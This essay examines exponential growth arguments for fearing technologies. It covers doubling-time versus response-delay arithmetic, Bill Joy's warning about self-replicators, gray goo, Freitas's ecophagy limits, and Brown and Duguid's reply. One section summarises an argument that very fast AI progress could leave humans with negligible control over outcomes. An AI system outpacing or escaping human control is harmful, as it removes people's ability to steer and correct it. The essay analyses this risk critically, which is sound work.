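# Exponential growth as a reason to fear technologies, and whether it applies to AI

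## Exponential growth and what it does to control

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows in proportion to its present size. Twice as many bacteria produce twice as many new bacteria in the next hour, so the colony keeps doubling in the same length of time. People have long feared that a technology growing this way will have spread too far to stop by the time they notice something going wrong, and that it will double several more times while they argue about what to do. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made this argument in 2000 against machines and organisms that copy themselves. Others made it about the internet, and many people now make it about AI.

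The physicist Albert Bartlett called our "inability to understand the exponential function" humanity's greatest shortcoming. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes him and applies the point to AI. It argues that people expect change to follow a straight line and exponential growth looks slow at first, so policymakers risk underestimating how disruptive AI will be. That may well be right, but people use "exponential" for several kinds of growth, and some are much easier to stop than others.

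### Three shapes of growth

An exponentially growing quantity follows the formula

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the amount at the start, t is the time elapsed and T is the doubling time, which stays the same throughout. The systems scientist Donella Meadows gave the usual shortcut for finding T: divide 70 by the percentage growth per year. World oil consumption grew at 7 percent a year until the 1970s, so it doubled every ten years, and in each of those decades the world used as much oil as in all its previous history. Then the doubling stopped. Meadows thought it had to, because each decade the industry would have needed to discover twice as much oil as in the decade before.

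Logistic growth starts out exponential and levels off as it nears a limit, tracing an S-curve. Its equation has one extra term, for the limit K:

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

The left side is the speed of growth at a given moment, and r is the growth rate at the start (0.693 divided by the early doubling time). While N is tiny next to K, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the growth is exponential for all practical purposes. At half of K the growth rate has dropped by half, and close to K almost nothing remains of it. Solving the equation gives the size at any date:

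N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × e^(−rt))

Epidemiologists fit this curve to outbreaks. *Shigellosis seasonality and transmission characteristics in different areas of China*, a modelling study of a bacterial dysentery, used it to date the stages of an epidemic. New cases peak at the midpoint of the curve. The change from slow to fast growth comes 1.317/r earlier, when the total works out to about 21 percent of its final value.

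Hyperbolic growth outruns both, because the growth rate rises with size and each doubling takes less time than the last. If successive doublings take 64 years, then 32, then 16 and so on, infinitely many doublings take 128 years in total, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. No real quantity can become infinite, so that date is useful mainly as a limit on how long the equation can hold.

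One such deadline is 13 November 2026. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two co-authors fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and found that the population would become infinite on about that day. Von Foerster thought technology would keep people fed and that they would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). The exact date was at least partly a joke, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), since 13 November was his birthday. But the curve was a serious fit to the data, and it matched population growth for longer than one might guess.

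### What is growing

Any quantity can follow one of these curves. In arguments about technology, the quantity is usually the technology's spread, improvement or self-acceleration, and writers easily switch from one to another.

Spread is growth in the number of copies or users. Copies make more copies, or users draw in other users, until the available machines or people run out.

A technology's performance can improve exponentially without any copying. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The usual explanation is that chip companies expected the market to grow exponentially and pushed the technology to keep up, which turned the forecast into a design target. If they had stopped investing, the doubling would have stopped too.

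Self-acceleration means improvement that speeds up further improvement, as when better design software lets engineers finish its next version sooner. If that feedback is strong enough, the doubling time shrinks and growth becomes hyperbolic.

Evidence that a technology is growing exponentially in one respect is not evidence that it is growing that way in another. A program that copies itself across a network can reach every vulnerable machine without becoming more capable, and a product's performance can double while hardly anyone uses it. The computer scientist Peter Denning (2017) argued that faster chips are of little use unless the surrounding system supports the speed, and that faster systems are of little use unless people adopt them quickly. Chips, systems and adoption each had to grow exponentially, or the slowest would have held back the rest. He suggested that information technology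 may be unique in sustaining such growth at all three levels, which is a good reason not to assume the same of other technologies.

A steady doubling of performance does not show that a technology is speeding up its own improvement. If each improvement strongly sped up the next, the doublings should come closer together. A doubling time that stays flat for years means either that this feedback is weak or that the work is getting harder about as fast as the tools are getting better. Even a shrinking doubling time proves little by itself, because a surge in funding can also shorten it.

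O'Neill and colleagues show how easily different kinds of growth can be confused. They compare doubling times for AI's technical performance, its research and development, and investment in it with Moore's law. The compute (computing power) that developers used to train frontier models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. The smallest model able to solve a given hard problem halved in size every three months. The difficulty of the tasks that models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. From this last trend, they conclude that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years.

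All three series measure improvement or the inputs behind it. None counts copies or users, and none shows that AI is speeding up its own development. The last series uses time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate (here 80 percent). Calling a system "three times as capable" because it completes tasks three times as long is more a choice of words than a measurement, and O'Neill and colleagues leave open whether the trend holds for real-world tasks.

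### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case for fear runs like this:

1. The technology grows exponentially.
2. Its harm becomes visible late, when the technology is already large.
3. An effective response takes a roughly fixed time, however fast the technology is growing.
4. Therefore the response comes too late.

The middle two steps draw on an older idea. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change early on, before anyone knows what its effects will be. Once it is in wide use, the effects are plain, but people and businesses depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. The dilemma does not require exponential growth, since a technology that spreads over fifty years can become just as entrenched.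 But fast growth shortens the period in which people know enough to act and can still change the technology easily.

The third premise is partly a claim about institutions. In an essay for the Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, David Rejeski listed unstated assumptions that public bodies make. One is that the world outside an organisation will not change faster than the organisation does. Another is that feedback is low or negative, so things do not spin out of control. If he is right, many agencies have never asked how long they take to respond, because they never expected it to matter.

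AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about existential risk from AI, applies a version of the argument to AI without using the word "exponential". Its page *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* starts from the premise that advancing AI may bring very rapid change. It argues that people need time to make choices that are better than random, so faster change leaves them less control. Change could become so fast that human involvement is negligible, and a future that humans take no part in choosing is likely to be bad by human standards. The page compares this to stopping a car, where even perfect brakes are not enough if the driver has no time to react.

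AI Impacts separates several kinds of speed that could have this effect. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace. New AI systems may arrive faster than comparable technologies did in the past, AI may produce other inventions, such as weapons, at an unusual rate, and society may change faster as a result. AI Impacts also lists objections, two of which bear directly on the premises above. The first is that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. If so, the response time is not fixed, and the third premise is weaker. The second is that the same reasoning seems to justify alarm about a wide range of technologies, and it is not clear that it picks out the ones worth worrying about. The second objection seems more damaging, because an argument that applies to nearly everything that grows fast needs a further test to identify the real dangers.

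### Delay against doubling time

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Something that grows by 1 percent a year is growing exponentially, and almost any government could respond in time. The argument needs numbers, and it needs only two of them: the doubling time T, and the response time D, which runs from the first sign of a problem to an effective countermeasure. While the response is under way the problem multiplies by

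2^(D/T)

Suppose two problems grow exponentially, and the countermeasure to each takes 14 days to arrive. By then, a problem that doubles daily is 16,384 times as large. One that doubles every 120 days has grown by about 8 percent, which hardly anyone would notice.

| Doubling time T | Growth during a 14-day response | Growth during a 180-day response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16,384-fold | past any physical limit |
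| 7 days | 4-fold | about 55 million-fold |
| 30 days | 1.4-fold | 64-fold |
| 120 days | 1.08-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 2 years | 1.01-fold | 1.2-fold |

Only the ratio of D to T matters. A doubling time of 120 days is harmless if the response takes two weeks. If the response is a law that takes two years to pass and enforce, the same doubling time means growth of about 68-fold. So the claim that a technology "doubles every few months" is incomplete until someone specifies who has to respond and how long that takes them.

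Response time is also usually the sum of several delays. Someone has to notice the problem, work out the cause, agree on a remedy, build it and get it to the places that need it. A fault that an engineer could fix in an afternoon may wait a year for a decision. Penn State's course notes on systems, *1.7 Growth, Delays, and Tipping Points*, explain that such delays add up and that the system drifts further off balance while they last. The notes add that large systems respond more slowly than small ones, so communities often change faster than nations.

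Earlier warning helps, though less than one might hope. If better monitoring catches a problem at a tenth of the size at which people used to notice it, they gain log₂(10), or about 3.3, doubling times. That is more than a year for a problem that doubles every 120 days, but a little over three days for one that doubles daily.

### Control as removal

Defenders can also control a program's spread by removing copies while it is still growing, which the calculation so far has left out. Suppose each copy makes b new copies a day, and defenders remove a fraction d of all existing copies each day. The total then grows at the rate b − d, so it shrinks whenever d exceeds b, however large it has become.

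Epidemiologists express the same condition using the reproduction number, the average number of new copies or infections that each existing one causes. Here it equals b/d, because a copy survives for 1/d days on average and makes b copies a day. The spread continues if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Small differences near 1 have large effects. Starting from 1,024 copies, ten generations at a reproduction number of 1.1 give about 2,660, while ten at 0.9 leave about 360. Defenders can therefore stop the spread without preventing every infection. If each infection causes three others, preventing slightly more than two thirds of those is enough.

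Removal, however, has to keep pace with the number of copies. Suppose a team can clean 500 machines a day and the infection doubles daily. If the team starts when 400 machines are infected, it finishes on the third day. If it starts at 600, it falls behind, and the number of infected machines passes 2,000 on the fourth day. Delay therefore decides the outcome, as in the argument set out in premises. An automatic update that cleans a constant share of infected machines each day has no such threshold, and if it is already running when the infection begins, it also removes most of the delay.

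None of this applies to improvement. Cleaning infected machines can't undo a better chip design, and a performance score has no reproduction number. Slowing improvement requires limiting its inputs, such as money, hardware and skilled people.

### Why an early curve does not reveal its ceiling

Anything that spreads has a limit, because the supply of machines or people is finite. Knowing that limit early would help a great deal, but early figures are almost useless for estimating it.

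If one machine in a network of a million is infected and infections start out doubling every day, an exponential curve gives 1,024 infected machines on day 10, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of one million gives 1,023. No real count of infections is accurate enough to tell the two curves apart. Changing the ceiling barely affects the logistic figure for day 10, which is 1,014 with a limit of 100,000 machines and 1,024 with a limit of ten million. On day 15 the original curves are still only about 3 percent apart, at 32,768 and 31,728. The logistic curve bends near day 20, when it reaches about 512,000 machines, or half the network, and the exponential curve has passed one million.

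The same problem occurs in real outbreaks. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reconstructed the 2003 SARS epidemic in the Toronto area, which came in two waves, and estimated how soon case counts could have revealed each turning point. The delays were ten days for the first, five for the second (when the outbreak began to grow again) and seven for the third. The forecast of the second wave's final size was 223 cases with data up to 25 May, rose to 271 four days later, and settled near 249 in June. Those errors are modest, but the forecasts came after the wave had passed its turning point.

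Even a curve that has fit the data closely for a long time can still fail. Von Foerster's curve was more accurate than conventional population projections through the 1960s and 1970s, as the economist Javier Birchenall points out in an essay that Nautilus reported. Anyone who assumed an early slowdown would have done worse than von Foerster, even though his curve predicted an infinite population. Then population growth slowed and the model broke down. The world now has about 8.3 billion people, according to DeGeurin. Birchenall attributes the failure to von Foerster's assumption that the conditions of his own time were permanent. An observer in 200 BCE who extended the Neolithic trend would have made a similar mistake and expected today's population by the year 1000.

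Knowing what limits the growth does help with forecasting. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found that estimates of the final number of cases stabilised only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. But Zika depends on mosquitoes, and local mosquito numbers fall sharply from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016. When the modellers fixed a plausible date for it in advance, their estimates converged as more data came in. Dates nearer the real turning point gave estimates nearer the figure later obtained from the complete data.

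## Bill Joy's warning about technologies that copy themselves

Bill Joy feared the growth of technologies that can copy themselves. In 2000 he was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems and had spent much of the previous 25 years on computer networking, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics could end the human species. His unease began in 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him eagerly predict that people would fuse with robots or become them.

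### Joy's premises

Joy argued that these three technologies differ from earlier ones because their products can reproduce. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, whereas one bot can become many and get out of control. Someone has to build more bombs to do more damage with them, but a single release of a replicator (anything that makes copies of itself that can also make copies) may be enough to cause growing damage.

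Joy also expected the new self-copying technologies to need no rare materials or large facilities, so anyone with the knowledge could use them. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required closely guarded information and raw materials that almost nobody could get, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. He called the threat from the new technologies "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared it would give a few individuals a power that only states had held.

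Joy argued that competition would keep the work going. Governments developed the weapons of the twentieth century, largely in their own laboratories, while companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit. Each advance would look sensible by itself, and nobody would make money by publicising the dangers. There might also be no obvious last step at which to stop. The Manhattan Project ended in a test that was large and hard to carry out, but Joy thought a breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication could come suddenly, so people who waited until the danger was plain might act too late.

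Joy worried much less about replication on computer networks, though it was the kind he knew best. At worst, he wrote, it disables a machine or takes down a network or a service. He feared replicators that could do damage in the physical world. But network replicators could also do more physical damage as people connect more equipment to networks, and people have connected a great deal since 2000.

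Joy's argument about robots relied on Moore's law. He had expected chip progress to run into physical limits around 2010, until work on molecular electronics convinced him that single molecules could replace etched transistors and keep it going for another 30 years. Machines in 2030 would then be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, after twenty doublings at one every 18 months. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible, and that it was "only a small step" from there to robots that make evolved copies of themselves.

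The argument about robots is the weakest part of the essay. Faster chips do not provide the software for an intelligent machine or a way for it to reproduce. Joy knew the software problem well, having struggled throughout his career to make programs reliable. A robot that copies itself would also need metals, motors and chips, which so far come from mines and very large factories, so the claim that knowledge alone is enough hardly fits robots. It fits genetic engineering far better, because organisms already copy themselves. Joy's main worry there was that somebody might create a plague, by accident or on purpose.

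### Gray goo

Joy drew his warning about nanotechnology largely from *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) trace the general idea further back, to a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson said he expected people to learn to build self-reproducing machines in the next century.

Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines that would build products molecule by molecule and could also build more assemblers. He asked readers to picture one floating in a bottle of chemicals and copying itself in 1,000 seconds. The two then make two more, and so on. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion. With unlimited chemicals, they would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but the bottle would run dry long before that.

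In the frightening version, the replicators don't need a bottle of chemicals. Drexler described tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that could live off almost anything, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem. Although the replicators need not be gray or gooey, Drexler used the name to emphasize that something could outcompete every living thing and still be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass.

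Drexler (2004) explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that he had sketched a worst case because he feared readers would be too taken with the benefits to think about the risks. He had not expected swarms of nanobugs to dominate the public's idea of the field.

### How fast replicators could consume the biosphere

Neither Drexler's passage nor Joy's essay contained a calculation of how quickly this could happen or what might slow it down. Soon after Joy's essay came out, Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, published one in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" was his word for eating the environment.

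He began with the smallest machine that could plausibly do the job. It would have about 70 million atoms and two arms, each placing a million atoms a second, and it might copy itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. At the theoretical maximum, the total mass of replicators would grow as

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the 100-second copying time. The formula assumes that each new part goes to work as soon as it exists, so the mass doubles every 69 seconds. Getting from one machine to about 1.2 million billion kilograms, roughly the carbon content of all living things, takes about 109 doublings, or a little over two hours.

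Any response that people had to organise would come too late. But Freitas then considered the physical limits on how fast replicators could spread. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single release site, or 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. A laboratory accident therefore could not consume the biosphere in two hours, though a carefully prepared attack might come closer.

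Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that turning a kilogram of living matter into diamond-like machinery would release about 100 megajoules, so too many replicators working at once would heat the planet. If they worked slowly enough to add only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to finish. Faster replicators would run hotter, which would make them detectable sooner.

He also considered a case where the replicators raise the average surface temperature to 27°C, which would itself be a disaster. They would grow exponentially only until they weighed about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 percent of the mass of all life. Ignoring the time they need to spread, that would take less than two hours. Heat would then limit their growth, and each further doubling would take about twice as long as the one before. The last 17 or so doublings, in which they consume the rest of the biosphere,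 would take about seven months.

This is less reassuring if the 100-megajoule figure is too high. Drexler thought the theoretical minimum might be a thousand times lower. At that level, the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in the replicators' food. Freitas knew of no design that came near that efficiency, and pointed out that plants, after eons of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon.

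Replicators could also avoid a heat signal by growing slowly, but then they would need many years, and inspectors could find them by taking samples. New growth might replace the biomass they removed if they stayed below a threshold rate, which is somewhere between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass a year.

Another of Freitas's cases is "gray dust", airborne replicators that run on sunlight and build themselves from gases in the air. They would double about every half hour and, again ignoring the time needed to spread, black out the sky in two days. Freitas thought instruments would notice the dust at 1 percent of the density needed to do this, 3.5 hours before the sky went black. Even instruments that could detect it at a hundred-millionth of that density would give only about 14 hours' warning.

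But once the sky is dark, the particles shade one another and growth stops being exponential, so they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Freitas proposed a fleet of defensive robots, unable to copy themselves, that would act too late to prevent the darkness but would end it by dragging a fine net through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours.

Freitas expected more difficulty with attackers who only want to destroy living things. Their replicators could multiply in secret, then stop copying and turn to destruction. He thought it best to catch them while they are still multiplying. At that stage, defensive machines can hold the population constant if

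M_defence ≥ (t_destroy / τ) × M_replicators

where t_destroy is the time a defender needs to find and disable one replicator. If that takes a tenth of the time a replicator needs to copy itself, the defence can be a tenth of the replicators' mass. This is the same condition as a reproduction number of 1, with destruction just keeping up with copying.

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch every scenario early, but that vigilance requires extensive preparation. In his gray dust plan, each of a million sites, about one per town, has 88 kilograms of defensive robots ready to launch. People would have to agree on the threat, pay for the defence and build it before anything went wrong, so that nearly all of the slow work was done before exponential growth began.

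He therefore recommended infrared satellites to look for artificial hot spots, a long research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological machines that forage and copy themselves. He thought an accident highly unlikely, because building such a machine would take long, deliberate work. Joy was not reassured, and replied in late 2000 that a shield of this kind was "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

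### Factories instead of free-living replicators

Freitas assumed that somebody might want to build such a replicator. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that there was no good reason to build one. Drexler had modelled his first proposals on biology, so they featured self-replication heavily, according to *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded. Later designs were much more like ordinary factories, with nanoscale parts fixed in place inside a larger machine.

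Such a factory could still make the parts for a second one, so production capacity could grow exponentially. But it could not move around, live off natural resources or mutate. Drexler compared it to a desktop printer. Its owners could stop it by switching it off or withholding its raw materials.

Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of what gray goo would need in one tiny package:

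- the ability to move through the environment
- a shell to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light
- a complete set of blueprints and a computer to read them
- a metabolism that breaks random chemicals down into usable feedstock
- a fabricator that turns the feedstock into new machines

A factory needs only the last of these at the nanoscale. Adding the rest would take a lot of engineering and produce nothing customers would want to buy.

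This undercuts Joy's premise about competition, at least for nanotechnology. Companies would compete to build better factories, and a free-living replicator would be a costly distraction. But this argument does not rule out gray goo. Drexler accepted that physical law permits runaway replicators, and he and Phoenix wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous one. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought someone might still build one for blackmail, or for the thrill people get from writing computer viruses. Drexler was more worried about what governments and companies would deliberately do with advanced nanotechnology, including making weapons that do not replicate.

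Joy based his alarm on a forecast that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it had not happened by 2020. The factory argument makes gray goo a much less urgent concern. It doesn't weaken Joy's fear of an engineered plague, because a bacterium already has everything on the list.

### How much to give up

Joy considered defences against these technologies but rejected them. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had suggested a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would attack escaped replicators. Joy objected that nothing could guarantee it would never attack the biosphere itself, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. The only realistic alternative he saw was to limit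 the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment.

Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 later extended to other countries. As Joy told it, the United States realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then easily copy them. He admitted that checking compliance would be much harder for technologies with large commercial markets. Inspectors would need unprecedented access, online as well as in laboratories, and companies and citizens would lose some privacy. Scientists would have to adopt a code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it. The precedent is less encouraging than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union secretly went on making biological weapons after joining the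 convention.

Some people adopted the idea in its broadest form. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits the essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, the ETC group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, shared Joy's fear of self-replicating technologies and wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought them infeasible. He believed these sceptics were assuming that progress would continue at its current rate, when the rate was doubling about every decade. If it kept doubling, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Anyone who accepts that figure has to expect both the dangers and the cures to arrive sooner.

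He nevertheless thought that giving up whole fields would fail. Nanotechnology was the result of countless separate miniaturisation projects in every branch of engineering, so there was no single programme to cancel. A ban would deprive sick people of treatments and drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would continue it.

Kurzweil favoured what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers would agree not to build machines that can replicate in a natural environment or that carry their own instructions for doing so. Under Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture, each machine would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server, so whoever runs the server could stop the copying. Kurzweil noted that this is impossible in biology, where every cell carries its own genes. His best safeguard therefore can't be used in biology, where Joy's case is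 strongest.

For everything else Kurzweil relied on regulation, surveillance and technical "immune systems", and he offered computer viruses as a test case. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would destroy the networks they spread through. He put the damage they were doing by 2000 at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit people got from computers and communication links. He conceded that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought this strengthened his case because people release them more casually and defend against them less seriously than they would something lethal.

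That comparison has two weaknesses. A low average is weak evidence about the worst case, and one successful plague would prove Joy right. Greater urgency also doesn't always make the response faster. People can restore a computer from a backup in an afternoon, but a new vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured however frightened everyone is. Computer worms would soon be a harder test of even the part about networks.

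Freitas and Merkle pressed the objection further. They expected any attempt to block nanotechnology to fail, and to hold back responsible groups first, leaving the world without defences when somebody else built a weapon with it. They quote Glenn Reynolds on a British law of 1875 that barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. Reynolds says that, as a result, German missiles later hit London rather than British missiles hitting Germany. That seems to attribute too much to one law, but Freitas and Merkle's proposal does not depend on it. They wanted governments to ban the most dangerous designs outright and regulate the rest by risk, much as the law distinguishes between highway flares, firecrackers and nuclear explosives.

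In late 2003 Joy said that these technologies would not stop on their own, and that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start". Freitas and Merkle took this as a concession. It may have been one, but slowing everyone else down would also give the good guys a head start. By then hardly anyone in the dispute was defending free-living nanomachines, and the disagreement was about how much related research people should give up to prevent them.

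### Copying or cheap access

Joy's argument relies on both copying, which determines how much harm a single release can do, and easy access, which determines how many people could cause a release.

Suppose each group that could release a weapon has a one in a thousand chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. With N such groups, the chance of at least one release in a year is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

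With ten governments, the chance of at least one release in a year is about 1 percent. With ten thousand small groups, it is over 99.99 percent, and about ten releases are expected every year. Ten bombs a year would be terrible, but each would do limited damage, whereas a single release of a replicator that nobody can stop would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Joy needs both self-copying and easy access for his darkest conclusion, but easy access seems to me to matter more. The smallpox virus copies itself and killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Since its eradication, only two laboratories officially hold it, which is few enough to watch. Defenders can also fight copying after a release by pushing the reproduction number below 1. But Joy said of ideas that "once they are out, they are out," and likewise nobody can recall knowledge that is already public.

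Joy's remedy, relinquishment, works best when the dangerous activity needs something that inspectors can find, such as special equipment or a rare material. If knowledge alone is enough, inspectors have very little to look for. Joy proposed stopping before the knowledge exists, but then somebody has to identify the dangerous line of research years before it produces anything dangerous, which is the difficult half of Collingridge's dilemma.

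Easy access is also the premise with the least evidence behind it. Joy offered it as a forecast. Freitas, who calculated how fast replicators could consume the biosphere, thought one could only result from a long, deliberate effort, and the list of things it would need suggests the same. Even in biology, a small group with a published method would still need more work to produce a working weapon. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid criticised Joy more broadly for tunnel vision, because he projected the technology's development without considering society.

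## The reply that surroundings and institutions limit growth

*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) was one of the most thorough replies to Joy at the time. Brown was chief scientist at Xerox, and Duguid was a social researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. They accepted that technologies able to copy themselves are dangerous, but disputed Joy's claim that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". They argued that the brakes lie mostly outside the technology, in the natural surroundings it depends on and in the laws, markets and organisations that people build around it.

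### Counting from one to a million

In an earlier and shorter reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) made fun of forecasters who count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". These forecasters treat every step towards a new technology after the first as trivial. One example is Joy's "small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species. He seems to have based it partly on an article about self-copying peptides (short chains of amino acids), and even the article's author was unsure whether the finding was important or "a mere curiosity".

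Brown and Duguid could check predictions about nuclear power against a longer record. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that every household would have its own supply of uranium and that cars would run on reactors the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Brown and Duguid attribute this to protesters, regulators and worried neighbours, as well as cost and technical trouble.

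That is strong evidence against predicting the future from a technology alone, but weaker evidence about replicators. A nuclear plant takes years to build and needs a licence and a great deal of money, so its opponents have many chances to stop it. If they succeed, the plant does not rebuild itself. A virus makes new copies of itself without needing a licence for each one.

Genetically modified crops are a closer comparison, because plants reproduce. In the late 1990s the industry looked unstoppable. Then European campaigners turned to courts and regulators, Indian protesters attacked seed companies, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. One supporter of food biotechnology told the New York Times that it was "dead".

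That was premature. Farmers now grow modified crops on several times as much land as in 2000, mostly in the Americas. The backlash kept planting very low in Europe but did not stop the technology from spreading elsewhere.

Brown and Duguid also mention StarLink, a modified maize that American regulators had approved only for animal feed but that got into human food. The company behind it, Aventis CropScience, had earned less than $1 million from licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with contaminated crops. Institutions responded and made the mistake very expensive, but only after the maize had escaped the limits they had set. That delay was tolerable because the maize did little or no harm, but the same delay with a pathogen would be much more dangerous.

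### What Malthus predicted

Brown and Duguid's main historical example was Thomas Malthus, the economist who warned in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply. By their account, he extrapolated that by 2000 there would be 256 times as many people and only nine times as much food. The world's population grew about sixfold. Farming became far more productive, and families in industrial cities had fewer children. Brown and Duguid argue that Malthus missed both changes because he treated people and food as if mathematical laws fixed their growth.

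The 256-fold figure was not really a forecast, though. Malthus, in *An Essay on The Principle of Population*, took a doubling time of 25 years from the United States, where land was plentiful. He then asked what would happen to the whole world if "the restraints to population were universally removed". Eight doublings in 200 years give

2⁸ = 256

while food, which he supposed could grow by at most one fixed amount every 25 years, reaches

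1 + 8 = 9

He did not expect 256 times as many people, because there would not have been enough food for them. He argued that something always holds the population down to what the food supply can support. On that reading, six-fold growth is well within his nine-fold limit. So is today's population of 8.3 billion, since his rule would allow about ten times the billion or so people alive when he wrote.

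Malthus was wrong about what would limit population growth. In his first edition, he wrote that population "does invariably increase" wherever there is enough to live on, and that only misery or vice could check it. Brown and Duguid point out that, if so, birth rates should be highest in rich countries, but roughly the opposite is true. Even in the United States, where he got his doubling time, the population grew about 55-fold in the two centuries after 1800, including immigration and new territory, which is less than that doubling time implies.

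Malthus soon changed his mind in part. In the preface to the second edition of *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, he added a check on population that was neither vice nor misery, and said he had tried to soften his harshest conclusions. This check was moral restraint, meaning that people put off marriage until they could afford it.

Malthus knew that surroundings limit growth, but he picked the wrong limit. Anyone who expects a technology to stop at a particular barrier can make the same mistake.

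In their first reply, Brown and Duguid had also called Malthus a self-unfulfilling prophet, whose warning helped prevent the disaster he foresaw. That doesn't seem true of Malthus, since farmers who raised their yields and couples who had smaller families were mostly not following his advice. But the possibility makes a long list of failed warnings hard to interpret, because a danger that people averted can look just like one that never existed. Brown and Duguid themselves later wrote that Malthus's ideas helped justify the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. They worried that exaggerated fear of self-copying technology might likewise make civil liberties look like a luxury.

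### Replicators need somewhere to replicate

Brown and Duguid's best argument is that "replication is not an autonomous activity." Every replicator needs certain conditions around it, and people can often change those conditions even when they can't attack the replicator directly.

One of their examples is *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a seaweed that escaped through aquarium outlet pipes and spread across the sea floor off France and California. It grew fast because it found suitable water and no predators. It mainly harmed other seaweeds, which cannot organise a defence as people can. In California, divers found it in 2000, and crews soon covered the patches with tarpaulins and poisoned them with chlorine. Officials declared it eradicated there in 2006. In the Mediterranean it had been spreading since the 1980s, and by 2000 it covered too much seabed for anyone to remove.

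Public health works on the same principle. The reproduction number of a disease is roughly

R = c × p × L

where c is the number of contacts an infected person has each day, p is the chance that a contact passes the infection on, and L is the number of days the person stays infectious. Hand washing lowers p. Rules that make doctors report infectious diseases help officials find patients and isolate them, which lowers c. Campaigns against AIDS relied heavily on changing the practices that spread the virus, rather than attacking the virus itself.

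Because the three factors multiply, several weak measures can have a strong combined effect. Suppose each patient meets ten people a day, infects one in twenty of them and stays infectious for six days. Then R is 3, and the disease spreads quickly. If hand washing halves p and people halve their contacts, R falls to 0.75 and the outbreak shrinks. Either measure alone would lower R only to 1.5, and the outbreak would keep growing.

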